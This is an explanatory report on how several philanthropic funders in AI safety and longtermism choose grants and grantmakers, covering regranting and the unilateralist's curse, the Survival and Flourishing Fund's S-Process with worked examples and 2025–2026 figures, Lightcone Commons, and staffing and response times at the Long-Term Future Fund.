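The grantmaking.ai round used regrantors as reviewers. Anton Makiievskyi provided $1 million, and Kidd, Leech and Abramovitch were the first to review the applications. Of the 581 applications, 143 failed an initial screening and 91 won a reviewer's endorsement. Endorsement was not enough to get a grant, since only 33 projects, about 6% of those that applied, received money. The average grant was $30,303. Our researcher would have asked for a typical amount but would have been unlikely to get it. Nobody has announced a second round.

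### The most optimistic person decides

Regranting is exposed to the unilateralist's curse, the problem that worried the LTFF's managers. When many people can each act alone, the one who acts is likely to be the one who has most overestimated the benefits, even if everyone is careful and well-intentioned.

Suppose a project would do slight harm, and each evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it worth funding. The table gives the chance that it gets funded if they all judge it separately.

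| People who evaluate it | One approval is enough | Two approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 12 | 72% | 34% |
| 40 | 99% | 92% |

Twelve people gave substantial sums in Manifund's 2025 cycle, and there are about forty Speculators. If five people decided by majority vote, the chance would be below 1%.

But the same numbers apply to a project that is excellent and strange, if each person has a 10% chance of seeing its value. At least one of twelve regrantors would fund it 72% of the time, while the majority vote would almost always reject it. So the case for regranting depends on whether the projects that only one person likes are more often overlooked successes or ones the others were right to reject, and on how bad the worst of them are.

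The table probably overstates the risk that an ordinary proposal is wrongly approved, because most regrantors never evaluate most projects. People who work in the same field also tend to make the same mistakes, so each extra evaluator adds less risk than if evaluators' errors were unrelated. An applicant who goes from one funder to the next after each refusal raises the risk again.

A host organisation can screen grants for harm and let the regrantor judge their merit. The Future Fund did this for a program with more than 100 regrantors, and its staff found few proposals that looked harmful. This is mildly reassuring, although the staff could have shared the regrantors' blind spots. The staff also admitted that their caution might have blocked some worthwhile grants.

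Regrantors can correct for the problem themselves by asking why nobody else has funded a project. Nanda did this before giving $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine Asterisk. He thought existing funders had missed the fellowship, so he was not worried that better-informed people had turned it down. Public proposals make such checks easier if regrantors post their doubts as well as their endorsements. The Future Fund kept its list of regrantors private, which made it harder for outsiders to know whom to warn.

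Another option is to require a second opinion on large grants only. When Manifund launched, a commenter with LTFF experience said he preferred that fund's practice of averaging scores and thought he made better grants in a team. Chen agreed that voting made sense above some amount, perhaps $100,000, but leaned towards speed for grants below about $20,000. Only four grants in the 2025 cycle reached $100,000, but they made up a quarter of the money. A second reader for those four would have added little work.

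## How the S-Process turns recommenders' judgements into grants

A single enthusiastic recommender can also get a project funded at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, even though its recommenders have no budgets of their own. Software simulates which grants would follow from their evaluations if the funders trusted each of them with a certain sum, and the S stands for "simulation". Tallinn, Habryka and Andrew Critch, who helps run the fund, developed this method, according to the fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*.

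### Curves, turns and meetings

A recommender draws a curve for each application, showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The first dollars might pay for a researcher the project can't exist without, and the last for a slightly better office. The software doesn't allow the curve to rise as funding increases. In the 2021 round, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount of funding at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and how far the line between those points bent.

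The units are arbitrary. A recommender who doubles every value does not change the result, because the software compares each person's curves only with that person's other curves.

The recommenders then take turns until the simulated budget runs out (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). On each turn, the software assigns a small sum ($1,000 in 2021) to the project that has the highest value on that recommender's curves, given what everyone has assigned so far.

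Recommenders look at the result, argue about it and change their curves. They choose discussion topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like, and the software shows where they disagree most. For each application they evaluate, recommenders have to write a note as well as draw a curve, so that colleagues have something to respond to. Their numbers become final at the end of the last meeting.

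Each funder likewise draws curves for the recommenders, showing how much it values having each of them allocate the next dollar. In 2023 and 2025 the process also let funders adjust the final amounts. Funders can also make grants without a recommender's suggestion. Tallinn did this in 2023 when he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round finished. The recommenders' inputs produced $223,000 for the same group.

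The curves are still useful after a round ends. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, Survival and Flourishing Fund staff simulated a budget $5 million larger to show other donors where more money could go.

### A worked example

Suppose Ana is the only recommender and has $100,000 to divide between projects X and Y. She values the first dollar to X at 10 and the first dollar to Y at 6. For each project, the value of an additional dollar falls linearly, reaching zero when the project has received $100,000.

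The first $40,000 goes to X, because until then another dollar there is worth more than 6. After that, another dollar is worth the same at either project, and the software divides the remaining $60,000 to keep the two values equal. Lowering X's value by one point takes $10,000 and lowering Y's takes about $16,700, so Y gets $37,500 of this money and X gets $22,500.

X ends up with $62,500 and Y with $37,500, at which point the next dollar would be worth 3.75 in either project. The amounts x and y, in thousands of dollars, satisfy 10(1 − x/100) = 6(1 − y/100) and x + y = 100.

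Suppose the people behind X convince Ana that they could use $200,000. She still values the first dollar at 10, but the line falls half as fast, and X gets about $91,000. Applicants therefore gain from having plausible plans for spending a lot of money, even if their first $100,000 would achieve no more than before.

Another recommender, Ben, agrees with Ana about Y but thinks X is worthless. If each of them has $50,000, Ben spends all of his on Y. Ana then sees less value in giving Y more money, so she spends all of hers on X. Ben's objection reduces X's grant by $12,500. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a zero from one of two voters would have been enough to reject X.

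The effect is clearer with more sceptics and a third project, Z, that everyone values exactly as they value Y. The table also shows what would happen if the software averaged everyone's curves and spent the money as a single recommender would.

| Recommenders | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | $62,500 | $37,500 | Not in the round |
| Ana and Ben, $50,000 each | $50,000 | $50,000 | Not in the round |
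| Ana and three people who agree with Ben, $25,000 each | $25,000 | $37,500 | $37,500 |
| The same four people's curves, averaged | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Averaged across the four people, the first dollar to X is worth 2.5. The next dollar to Y or Z is still worth 3 after each has received $50,000, so averaging leaves X with nothing. Taking turns gives X $25,000 because Ana doesn't need anyone's agreement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund deliberately designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and it warns readers not to take the grants as the group's average opinion.

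Ana's support alone doesn't always get X funded, because the funders have to trust her with some money and X has to compete for it with everything else on her list. But colleagues who share some of her favourites help X indirectly by paying for part of those projects, which leaves more of her money for the rest of her list.

When money is plentiful, it can go to projects that no recommender is enthusiastic about. In the 2021 round, recommenders could draw a curve for "hold", an imaginary applicant representing saving the money for later, and at least some did.

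The 2025 results illustrate the rule. The Survival and Flourishing Fund marks a grant with an asterisk for each recommender who publicly disowns it. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, has two asterisks but was still recommended for $667,000. Of the 88 projects listed, 30 got their whole recommendation from a single track, although a track has three or six members and the published table doesn't show how many of them contributed.

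Recusals also matter less than they would in a committee. If a conflict of interest stops one recommender from funding an applicant, the others still can. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a Main Track recommender in 2025. His track recommended $46,000 for the institute, and the Freedom Track recommended $1.56 million.

### Why the funders decide last

If the funder in the example trusted Ana more than Ben and gave her $62,500 and him $37,500, X would regain the $12,500 it lost because of Ben's objection. The funder's opinion of the recommenders can therefore matter as much as their opinions of a project. In 2021 the most influential recommender directed about twice as much money as the least influential.

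Funders in the S-Process see the recommenders' judgements before deciding how much to give, Habryka explained in a conversation that Chen published as *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. They can see what another million dollars would pay for, read the recommenders' reasoning, and then give two million, one million or nothing. They don't have to trust a foundation with an endowment first.

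He also thinks that deciding last protects funders from a kind of cheating. Ana may love a project but expect Ben to pay for it, so she can rank it low and save her money for something Ben would never fund. If Ben does the same, a project they both love may get too little money. A funder who reads their notes may notice this and can put less money through both of them.

The drawback is that recommenders work for months without knowing how much money they will direct, and applicants can't predict what they will get.

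### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the fund already ran three tracks in 2024, and the writer Scott Alexander was on the Main Track. In 2025 the twelve recommenders and the Synthetic Mean Recommender produced recommendations for 88 grants totalling $34.33 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated $10–20 million for the Main Track and another $2–4 million for each specialised track. By mid-October 2026, that year's Main Round had reached $63.13 million across 115 grants, and the average grant had risen from about $390,000 to $549,000.

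| Source of the recommendation | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom Track | $2–4M | $13.99M | $2–4M | $31.22M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None | $3.58M | None | $10.40M |
| All other recommenders | $8–16M | $16.77M | $12–24M | $21.51M |
| Total | $10–20M | $34.33M | $14–28M | $63.13M |

The last 2026 figure is the total minus the other two. It falls within the estimate, so the Freedom Track and the Synthetic Mean Recommender account for the whole overshoot. The totals may still change, because the fund adds and corrects recommendations after announcing a round and sometimes withdraws one.

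The Freedom Track's recommenders directed half the money, but not all of it went to projects about freedom, because recommenders can fund applicants outside their own track. In 2025, applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million, those aimed at both freedom and fairness received $10.71 million, and those aimed at neither received $18.91 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund said that so much funding across tracks made the distinction between them less meaningful.

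The figure does show whom the funders trusted. If the Freedom Track again had three members in 2026, as planned, they directed an average of over $10 million each. The nine members planned for the other two tracks would have averaged about $2.4 million each. Tallinn and Moskovitz could presumably have kept the track to its $4 million by trusting its members with less, so applicants can learn little from the estimates about where the money will end up.

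The last row of the worked example shows how the Synthetic Mean Recommender would spend money. It is an average of the recommenders' curves, which the fund weights so that each person has equal influence. Funders can allocate money through it as they can through any recommender. The $10.40 million is the amount funders chose to spend according to the group's average opinion, and it partly offsets the rule that favours lone champions.

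In 2025, 31 of the 88 grants included money allocated through the average, and all 31 also received money from at least one track. Three organisations received 42% of the money allocated through the average: FAR AI, which does technical safety research, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. FAR AI received $676,000 through the average and $243,000 from the three tracks combined. This is probably because it had wide but moderate support, since a project that many recommenders like but none ranks first can do badly when they take turns. Ovelle Bio also received $108,000 through the average, so averaging doesn't filter out every controversial grant.

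About $9.7 million of the money recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges, which an organisation can collect only by raising money elsewhere. With a one-to-one pledge of $100,000, it has to raise another $100,000 to receive the full amount. The software valued these grants more highly to account for the outside money. This is reasonable if the pledge persuades people to give, but it overvalues the grant if they would have given anyway.

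In 2026 the fund also introduced three themed rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. It planned to distribute $2–4 million in each, separately from the Main Round.

### A serving recommender's criticism

In July 2026, while the Main Round was still under way, one of its recommenders published *SFF is very suboptimal*. He liked the basic idea of the S-Process, in which people with different views each get their best ideas funded and the funders keep control, but he objected to how the fund carried it out. Another recommender from the round endorsed all his criticisms in the comments, and the head of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, replied.

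The fund had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but one recommender found that the required tasks alone took much longer. He had to spend an hour skimming 150 to 200 applications and scoring his interest in each, which allowed 18 to 24 seconds per application. He also had to evaluate at least 50 of them. Even if skimming and meetings took no time, 30 hours would allow at most 36 minutes per evaluation.

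The organiser didn't dispute that the work took longer than 30 hours. He said the round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, and that the required work was otherwise the same. The critic thought he could have made good recommendations in 30 hours if he could have chosen how to spend them. Recommenders also have a reason to exceed any official limit, because those who do more work tend to persuade the funders to give more money based on their recommendations.

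He complained that the software was full of bugs, made it hard to move between applications and regularly deleted his changes. The organiser checked the edit log, found that one of his notes had reverted to an earlier version and three had lost text, and offered to help restore them. A bug had also made the skimming task impossible to finish for three proposals, and staff had fixed it within a day of hearing about it. The log supports the complaint about lost work, though four damaged notes may be fewer than "regularly" suggests.

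The organiser also pointed out that staff, not an AI system, had chosen the confusing short names for proposals, and that the company did interview its users. In response to the critic's complaint that recommenders divided the work poorly, he said they could claim applications to split it up. He admitted that the company's software was not consistently excellent and promised to collect feedback after the round.

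The applications were so long that the critic thought he had read none in full, and recommenders often relied on AI summaries. He wanted applications short enough that people would read them. The organiser feared that an easier form would attract more careless applications, which would compete with the serious ones for attention. A commenter who had written applications of over 100 pages for the US National Institutes of Health found the fund's form much easier, but complained of near-duplicate questions. Chen, who had applied for Manifund, called the fund's process the most complicated he had seen.

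Decisions came five months after the application deadline, and the critic pointed out that an organisation's plans and finances can change in that time. The organiser replied that Speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May. That helped the applicants they chose, but organisations that needed a large grant to start or expand still had to wait.

The critic thought these problems led to worse grants, but he estimated that the fund probably still achieved over half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. Nobody has measured the difference, and he based his estimate on past rounds and what he had seen of the process, because the funders had not yet made their decisions.

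His best evidence was that an experienced recommender had drawn curves implying that no applicant could make good use of more than about $1.7 million, and changed some of them after he objected. The colleague who endorsed the post thought she might be that recommender and said the curves had made more sense in context. But if a recommender's curves don't match her views and nobody notices, the software will calculate the wrong grants. He expected most such errors to be harder to spot.

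Matching pledges made this worse. He wrote that the fund explained the details only at the end of the process, and he suspected that several recommenders had left the settings at their defaults.

He also thought recommenders paid too little attention to how long an applicant's money would last and whether another funder, such as Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, would pay instead. A program officer can learn this by following an organisation for years, but recommenders leave after a round and often have no grantmaking experience.

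The S-Process can account for other funders' grants when it has the amounts. In 2023 the organisers of Lightspeed Grants settled their amounts first, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund entered them before calculating its own, to avoid accidentally funding the same need twice. The problem the critic described is harder to account for because it depends on what another funder would do later.

These two recommenders may not be typical. The critic predicted that at least three of the other five Main Track recommenders would report a negative experience overall, though he thought most of them were less pessimistic than he was. He still considered the fund substantially better than nothing, and hoped its funders would switch to the system Habryka was about to launch if it proved better.

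### Lightcone Commons

Habryka had helped build the S-Process and was proud of it, but he had come to think the fund's managers were too cautious and had too many opinions about what it should support. In his conversation with Chen, he said a decision to block Speculation Grants to advocacy organisations had pushed him to build an alternative. He estimated that the decision affected about 25 organisations and between $3 million and $10 million. The amounts were guesses, and he was about to compete with the fund.

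Lightcone Commons keeps the central idea of the S-Process but describes it more simply. Each evaluator writes a funding order, which sets out how they would spend the money if nobody else were giving. An evaluator might give the first $50,000 to one project, then divide further money between that project and another until a third becomes equally attractive. Funders also write funding orders, and can list evaluators as well as projects.

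When several funders want the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in total. Suppose one funder is giving $3 million and another $1 million. The larger funder wants a project to receive $100,000, and the smaller wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, and the smaller funder pays the last $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000.

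The $25,000 that the larger funder saved goes to the next project in its ranking. A new funder can therefore affect grants that it has no interest in. Evaluators also need to rank more projects than their expected budget would cover, because the budget will stretch to more projects if colleagues fund some of the same ones.

This rule saves funders from negotiating over who pays for each project, but they can still leave a project off their lists in the hope that others will pay for it. Before a round closes, if one funder changes their plans, all the others can change theirs, and every funder has to approve the final result. If the changes repeat in a cycle, Habryka will arrange a compromise or remove a funder. Funders who approve their grants but don't pay within two months lose access to future rounds.

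No participant can block a grant that someone else wants to make. Habryka reserves the right to refuse to process a payment through his own charity or company, but the funder can then send the money directly. One enthusiastic participant therefore has even more freedom here than at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The only protection against a bad idea is that other people may criticise it before the money goes out.

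Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application. Habryka told Chen that it made no sense to ask people to read about subjects they couldn't judge. An application outside everyone's specialty might therefore not get a serious reading from any evaluator, whereas at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as Habryka understands it, at least one recommender investigates each application. Habryka's staff first read every application and rate it from one to five stars. A commenter asked whether these ratings would influence who gets funded, and they easily could, since busy evaluators need some way to choose what to read first.

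The platform charges funders 3% on top of each grant, in addition to the evaluators' 2%, so a $25,000 grant to our researcher would cost the funders $26,250. Funders who give large amounts pay lower rates.

For 50 hours of work, an evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000, or $400 an hour, while one who directs $50,000 earns $20 an hour. The pay rewards evaluators whom funders trust, but it also gives them a reason to encourage giving, because they earn nothing for advising funders to keep their money when the applicants are weak.

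Direct grantors sometimes get money back when a round doesn't select their choice. Habryka encourages funders to refund part of a grant that narrowly misses selection, and to increase the budgets of grantors whose choices evaluators later rate highly. This should make direct grantors a little less afraid to fund something unusual.

Habryka expected funders to give $15–25 million in the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others gave as much, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. The provisional list also included about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed the following month. Several evaluators, including Soares, Mowshowitz and Habryka, had worked on Survival and Flourishing Fund rounds. Because the two systems share several evaluators and their largest donor, they may make more similar choices than their rules suggest.

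Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, and Habryka planned to announce recommendations by 23 October. Manifund's figure of $45 million for 2026 is a forecast and doesn't show what the round paid out. Rounds are planned for every three months at first. Habryka hopes to make them monthly in early 2027, which he thinks would cut the average wait for a decision to two or three weeks.

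## How people are chosen for these roles

The managers who closed the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in August 2026 chose not to give its name to the new team at EA Funds. One of them explained in *Closing the LTFF* that this was mainly because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Regranting programs and recommender rounds also depend on particular people, so it matters who picks those people and how.

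### Fund managers

According to EA Funds (2019), the committee chairs and the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed on new managers in 2019 after consulting committee members and outside advisers. Managers had no fixed term. In *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*, Vollmer and SamDeere (2021) called the old approach somewhat ad hoc and described its replacement, a private process that ran from December 2020 to February 2021. Existing managers could reapply, and EA Funds looked for new candidates through its own networks. It judged them on work tests, experience in grantmaking or other relevant areas, and formal and informal references. New managers started with a trial period, and terms lasted two years.

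Sixty-six new people applied for places on three funds, including the LTFF. Afterwards, the three committees had 13 members. At least five had served before, and one was Vollmer, filling in as a chair, so at most seven of the 66 got a regular place. EA Funds also began inviting guest managers for single rounds to hear other viewpoints and find future managers.

By 2023 the LTFF was recruiting openly. Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* linked to a form for anyone interested in becoming a manager. A commenter doubted that self-nomination would work, because people are bad at judging their own competence, and suggested using scouts and nominations instead. A reply explained that the fund would skim the forms and approach only the people it was really excited about. In October 2023 the fund advertised for a full-time chair.

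Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, advertised in August 2026 for an associate program officer who would spend over 80% of their time on grantmaking. EA Funds said it cared most about whether candidates took initiative without being asked and knew the field well enough to have independent views.

### Regrantors

Manifund started in 2023 with fourteen regrantors. The anonymous donor who provided most of the money nominated those with budgets of $400,000, and Manifund's staff chose those with $50,000. Others could apply for a budget, or for a listing on the site so that donors could support them.

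Two of the $50,000 budgets went to Chen and to Rachel Weinberg, who was building the website and had just married him. An anonymous commenter thought this looked like favouritism, since Weinberg had no record as a grantmaker. Chen replied that they both needed to make real grants to find out what was wrong with the site, and that they had told their main donor in advance. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and wrote that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker, but she thought her grants had made the site much better. Other commenters suggested that $10,000 would have been enough for testing.

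Manifund (2025) later published fuller criteria. It wanted people with a record of spotting undervalued projects early, who could spend at least five hours a month talking to grantees and writing up grants. It also wanted to cover more places, subjects and kinds of organisation. It mostly avoided existing grantmakers because they could already find money for projects they liked. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of the grantmaker Longview, because Longview rarely considered grants below $200,000.

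The 2026 criteria are looser. A regrantor needs at least one of taste, dealflow and hustle, preferably more. Manifund (2026) is now keen to invite professional grantmakers, who often come across projects too small or odd for their employers. It will also consider very busy people if their jobs bring them opportunities, and it doesn't think controversial opinions should disqualify anyone.

The same post lists 34 people Manifund would like to fund, though not all of them have agreed. They include employees of AI companies, investors, founders and policy advocates. If Manifund raises $2 million, it would like to give each of them $50,000, or $1.7 million in total. In its earlier appeal, Manifund proposed dividing a similar sum among ten to fifteen people.

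Even on this longer list, more than half of the 34 people already had ties to Manifund. Fifteen had been Manifund regrantors, and another four had received early Manifund grants. The category for people who would bring in new fields, countries or age groups lists only one person, and Manifund admits it could use more.

### Recommenders and evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly asked people to email a staff member with suggestions of recommenders for its 2026 rounds. It wanted recommenders for its three themed rounds and for the Freedom and Fairness tracks, with expertise ranging from brain preservation to legal work against monopolies in AI. It listed no expertise for the Main Track and did not explain how staff would choose among the names.

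The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders change a good deal from year to year. Nine of the twelve in 2025 let the fund publish their names. Three of those nine (Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and Irene Solaiman) were also on the 2024 list, each on the same specialised track as before. None of the four named Main Track members in 2025 was among the three named for that track in 2024. The real overlap could be larger, because six recommenders in 2024 and three in 2025 stayed anonymous. Anonymity may protect recommenders from lobbying, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether those recommenders have ties to the organisations they recommend.

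Bringing people back is useful because they have done the work before. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he started his fourth round already knowing the process and many of the applicants. He still felt very short of time, so a newcomer would presumably have found it harder.

Funders can bring in evaluators for Lightcone Commons, including their own employees, and Habryka personally selects the rest. He says he looks for expertise and strong track records, but he has not published a test or scoring system. Funders then decide which evaluators to trust, and Habryka advises funders who don't know any of the evaluators to spend about ten hours reading their work. Evaluators can use pseudonyms, but this makes Habryka less likely to select them and new funders less likely to give them money to direct.

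### The same people in several programs

The table lists people who have held at least two of these roles. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* grant report (2021) lists Gleave as part of the regular team. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) names Parikh as the fund's chair and Habryka as a co-author.

| Person | LTFF manager | Manifund regrantor | Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender | Lightcone Commons evaluator |
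|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | By 2019, until 2026 | – | – | 2026 |
| Caleb Parikh | By 2023, until 2026 | – | – | 2026 |
| Adam Gleave | 2021, left by 2023 | 2023 | – | – |
| Evan Hubinger | Joined after mid-2020, left by 2023 | From 2023 | – | – |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | – | – | 2021, 2024, 2025, 2026 | 2026 |
| Nate Soares | – | – | 2025 | 2026 |

Lightcone Commons draws most heavily on the older programs. Habryka's July 2026 announcement named seven confirmed evaluators for the first round, and four of them are in the table. Habryka also helped develop the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method, although the table doesn't count that as a recommender role. Manifund's regrantors overlap less with the other programs. None of the twelve people who gave substantial sums in Manifund's 2025 cycle is in the table, and nobody in the table has been both a Manifund regrantor and a recommender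 or evaluator.

These figures are minimums because they leave out anonymous recommenders, most recommenders from before 2024, and the Future Fund's regrantors, whose names the fund kept private. A broader definition of the roles would also include Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates for Lightcone Commons, and the three Manifund regrantors who reviewed applications for the grantmaking.ai round.

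The programs also recruit people they have funded. Three of Manifund's ten announced regrantors for 2025 (Tamay Besiroglu, Lisa Thiergart and Marius Hobbhahn) first came to Manifund as grantees. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who wrote the Aceso Under Glass account of receiving FTX money through a regrantor, is now a Lightcone Commons evaluator.

### Why the Long-Term Future Fund struggled to hire

Bergal had trouble finding managers, especially for technical AI safety, mostly because suitable people wanted to concentrate on their own work. She wasn't convinced they should do otherwise, and admitted that this made her bad at persuading them. Pay was probably not the main obstacle, since the fund offered it and Zhang wrote that he had declined to be paid until he began spending more time there.

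Bergal found that lowering the hiring standard didn't help, because people she considered less strong created more work for her, and she was already holding up decisions.

Adding a fund manager could slow a fund down if the chair's time limits how many applications it can decide and she has to check the new manager's work closely. Suppose, using invented figures, that she has five hours a week to check evaluations. She can check twenty at 15 minutes each if she trusts the managers' summaries, but only five if she has to spend an hour rereading each application. Training could shorten the checking, and Bergal had begun writing policies for new managers with that in mind. The training would be worth the effort only if the managers stayed, and many soon left.

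Regranting programs filled their places more easily because they asked less of people. The LTFF asked its managers to work at least five hours a week, though many worked less, and managers had to evaluate whatever applications came in. Manifund suggests five hours a month and lets regrantors choose which projects to look at. Bergal pointed out that Gleave had left the LTFF but was willing to be a Manifund regrantor. She thought the LTFF could switch to a similar system, but expected that it would then miss good projects that came in through the application form.

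A commenter on Bergal's post had heard from someone at Manifund that plenty of people volunteered to be regrantors, but getting them to make grants was harder. The commenter suggested that regrantors put down a deposit of perhaps $2,000 on a $100,000 budget and get it back after giving away half the budget. A Manifund regrantor preferred shorter deadlines, or a shared fund that faster regrantors could spend. The problem has persisted, since three of the ten regrantors announced for 2025 have no grants on Manifund's list for that cycle.

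### Funding people they already know

The former manager who criticised the LTFF in the comments on Bergal's post had left for lack of time after joining the board of Effective Ventures. They later decided not to return because they were sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision, especially after FTX.

The complaint was that busy managers fell back on people they already knew. In the former manager's experience, the fund easily found effective altruists and rationalists (members of the community around LessWrong) but was much less likely to notice promising people outside those groups. Managers also tended to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion of new or ambitious organisations, which made the fund less useful as an independent source of money.

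The way EA Funds chose managers probably made this worse. In 2021 it found candidates through its networks and assessed them using informal references, so the people judging applications were themselves already known in the community.

Anyone could apply to the fund without an introduction. From May 2023 to March 2024 it approved 159 of 825 applications, or 19%, according to Zhang and colleagues. But the figure doesn't separate applicants whom managers knew from those they didn't. Even a much higher approval rate for applicants they knew wouldn't prove favouritism, because people close to the field may write better proposals. A fairer test would have managers score some applications with the names removed, though a fund that judges applicants as much as their plans would lose a lot of useful information.

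The former manager wanted the fund to hire managers with more time and less expertise, support them better, and recruit from a wider pool. The former manager thought many people could do the job well under those conditions, but had not done the hiring and acknowledged that this might be wrong.

SoGive had tried something similar in its own grants program. Junior staff joined calls with applicants and wrote up notes, people with moderate experience reviewed the applications, and experts advised at important moments. When a junior was inclined to reject an application, a senior colleague rarely wanted to revive it. That may mean the juniors judged well, or that the seniors relied on their notes. SoGive also had only about 26 applicants, according to a reply from the fund's side, while the LTFF had around 1,000 a year. According to the same reply, the LTFF had tried more junior managers with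 mixed success, but having assistant managers at the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism community, had generally gone well.

EA Funds has now adopted the first of these remedies by giving the Transformative AI Fund a full-time team. In support, it cites its Animal Welfare Fund, which raised much more money after Karolina Sarek became its full-time head and hired staff. This is only one case, and raising money doesn't show that a fund is finding people it doesn't already know. *Closing the LTFF* disagrees about the main problem, arguing that noticing important and neglected considerations matters more than extra hours of evaluation, and that full-time grantmakers are less likely to develop that kind of insight.

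Manifund intentionally relies partly on regrantors' personal networks, which work best if regrantors know different people. In 2023, commenters complained that the first cohort came largely from the San Francisco Bay Area and included too few women and people from outside the sciences. Weinberg agreed about the geography and was disappointed that Manifund had so little representation even in the UK. A regrantor in Latin America replied that living there had basically no effect on what he funded. If he is typical, Manifund needs to consider whom its regrantors know as well as where they live.

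### Raising budgets after good grants

Manifund argues that it is easier to give talented people small budgets, and larger ones if they make good grants, than to expand a foundation. In principle, this approach also makes the first choice of people less important, because donors can correct mistakes later.

But a regrantor's results can take years to appear. The main success cited in Manifund's 2026 appeal is Timaeus, which regrantors funded in August 2023 and received a very large grant after merging with another group in 2026. Anyone setting budgets for 2024 or 2025 had to rely on how promising the 2023 grants still looked.

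Luck is also a problem when most grants are expected to achieve little. Suppose half of all regrantors are good and have a 10% chance of a major success with each grant, while the rest have a 5% chance. Each makes ten grants, and those with at least one major success get a bigger budget. About 65% of the good regrantors and 40% of the others would qualify, so good regrantors would make up only 62% of those who qualify, compared with 50% of the whole group. If each regrantor made forty grants and needed at least three major successes, that share would be about 71%. Half of the twelve main givers in Manifund's 2025 cycle made seven grants or fewer.

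When several people fund the same project, their individual records are harder to judge. Manifund's 2026 list cites Timaeus in favour of Hubinger, Abramovitch, Kidd and Weinberg, so one success counts towards four records. But Manifund says Kidd and Weinberg gave partly because Hubinger had, so their grants are partly evidence that they know whom to follow, which is useful but different from finding the project themselves.

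So far Manifund has hardly used past results to exclude anyone. It says it would welcome back every previous regrantor, with one possible exception, apparently meant as a joke. Everyone on the 2026 list would start with the same $50,000, whatever their record. Only Manifund's larger $5 million plan would give proven regrantors bigger budgets from the start.

A small budget is a better test of someone's initiative than of their judgment about grants. Within a few months, and with only $50,000 at risk, donors can see whether the person is finding projects, spending the money and explaining their decisions. Lightcone Commons will also provide quicker feedback on judgment, because evaluators can rate a direct grantor's choices in the next quarterly round. But that early, evaluators will mostly be judging whether they would have made the same grant.

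## Hours, delays and turnover at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund struggled to hire managers while its workload was multiplying. Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* gives the figures for both periods, and the last two rows of the table are derived from them.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
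| Money granted | $1.3M | $9.1M |
| Share of applications funded | 16% | 30% |
| Average grant | $38,000 | $35,000 |

The average grant hardly changed, so the fund grew by making many more small grants. Its managers had four times as many applications to judge, and somebody had to arrange nearly eight times as many payments. A foundation can give away seven times as much with little extra work by making larger grants to the same organisations.

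### Hours per application

Managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week, often fewer than the five the fund asked for, and by 2023 Bergal suspected that their hours were falling. They had no line manager to raise this with them. EA Funds had one full-time employee, Parikh, who ran all four of its funds.

The next table shows the estimated time this left for each application, assuming 50 working weeks a year. Bergal counted five managers in June 2020. She didn't say how many were active in 2022–23, so the later rows give estimates for four, six and eight.

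| Period and number of managers | 3 hours a week each | 5 hours a week each | 10 hours a week each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, five managers | 3 h 33 min | 5 h 55 min | 11 h 51 min |
| 2022–23, four managers | 41 min | 1 h 8 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 2022–23, six managers | 1 h 2 min | 1 h 43 min | 3 h 25 min |
| 2022–23, eight managers | 1 h 22 min | 2 h 17 min | 4 h 33 min |

Habryka's estimate of about 1.5 full-time staff comes to 60 hours a week, or six managers working ten hours each. He may have been counting part of Parikh's job, though. Managers had to fit emails, meetings and second readings into these hours.

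An hour and three-quarters isn't obviously too little for a $25,000 request, especially when some applications are hopeless at first glance. But nobody could be sure which week a manager would find the time. Bergal thought that even very conscientious people found it hard to combine fund work with a main job.

### Response times

Bergal reported a median response time of 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023. The mean was 54 days, but she calculated it over the fund's whole history and warned that it was very unstable.

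The two figures differ partly because they cover different periods. A few very slow replies also raise a mean much more than a median. If nine applicants each wait 29 days for a reply and a tenth applicant waits 279, the median is 29 days and the mean is 54.

In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a member of the team gave similar figures of about one and two months, and called them "obviously very bad". The next month, the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) reported a median response time of 28 days, with a long tail of much slower replies. The typical wait was therefore stable, and the fund's worst failures were these slow replies.

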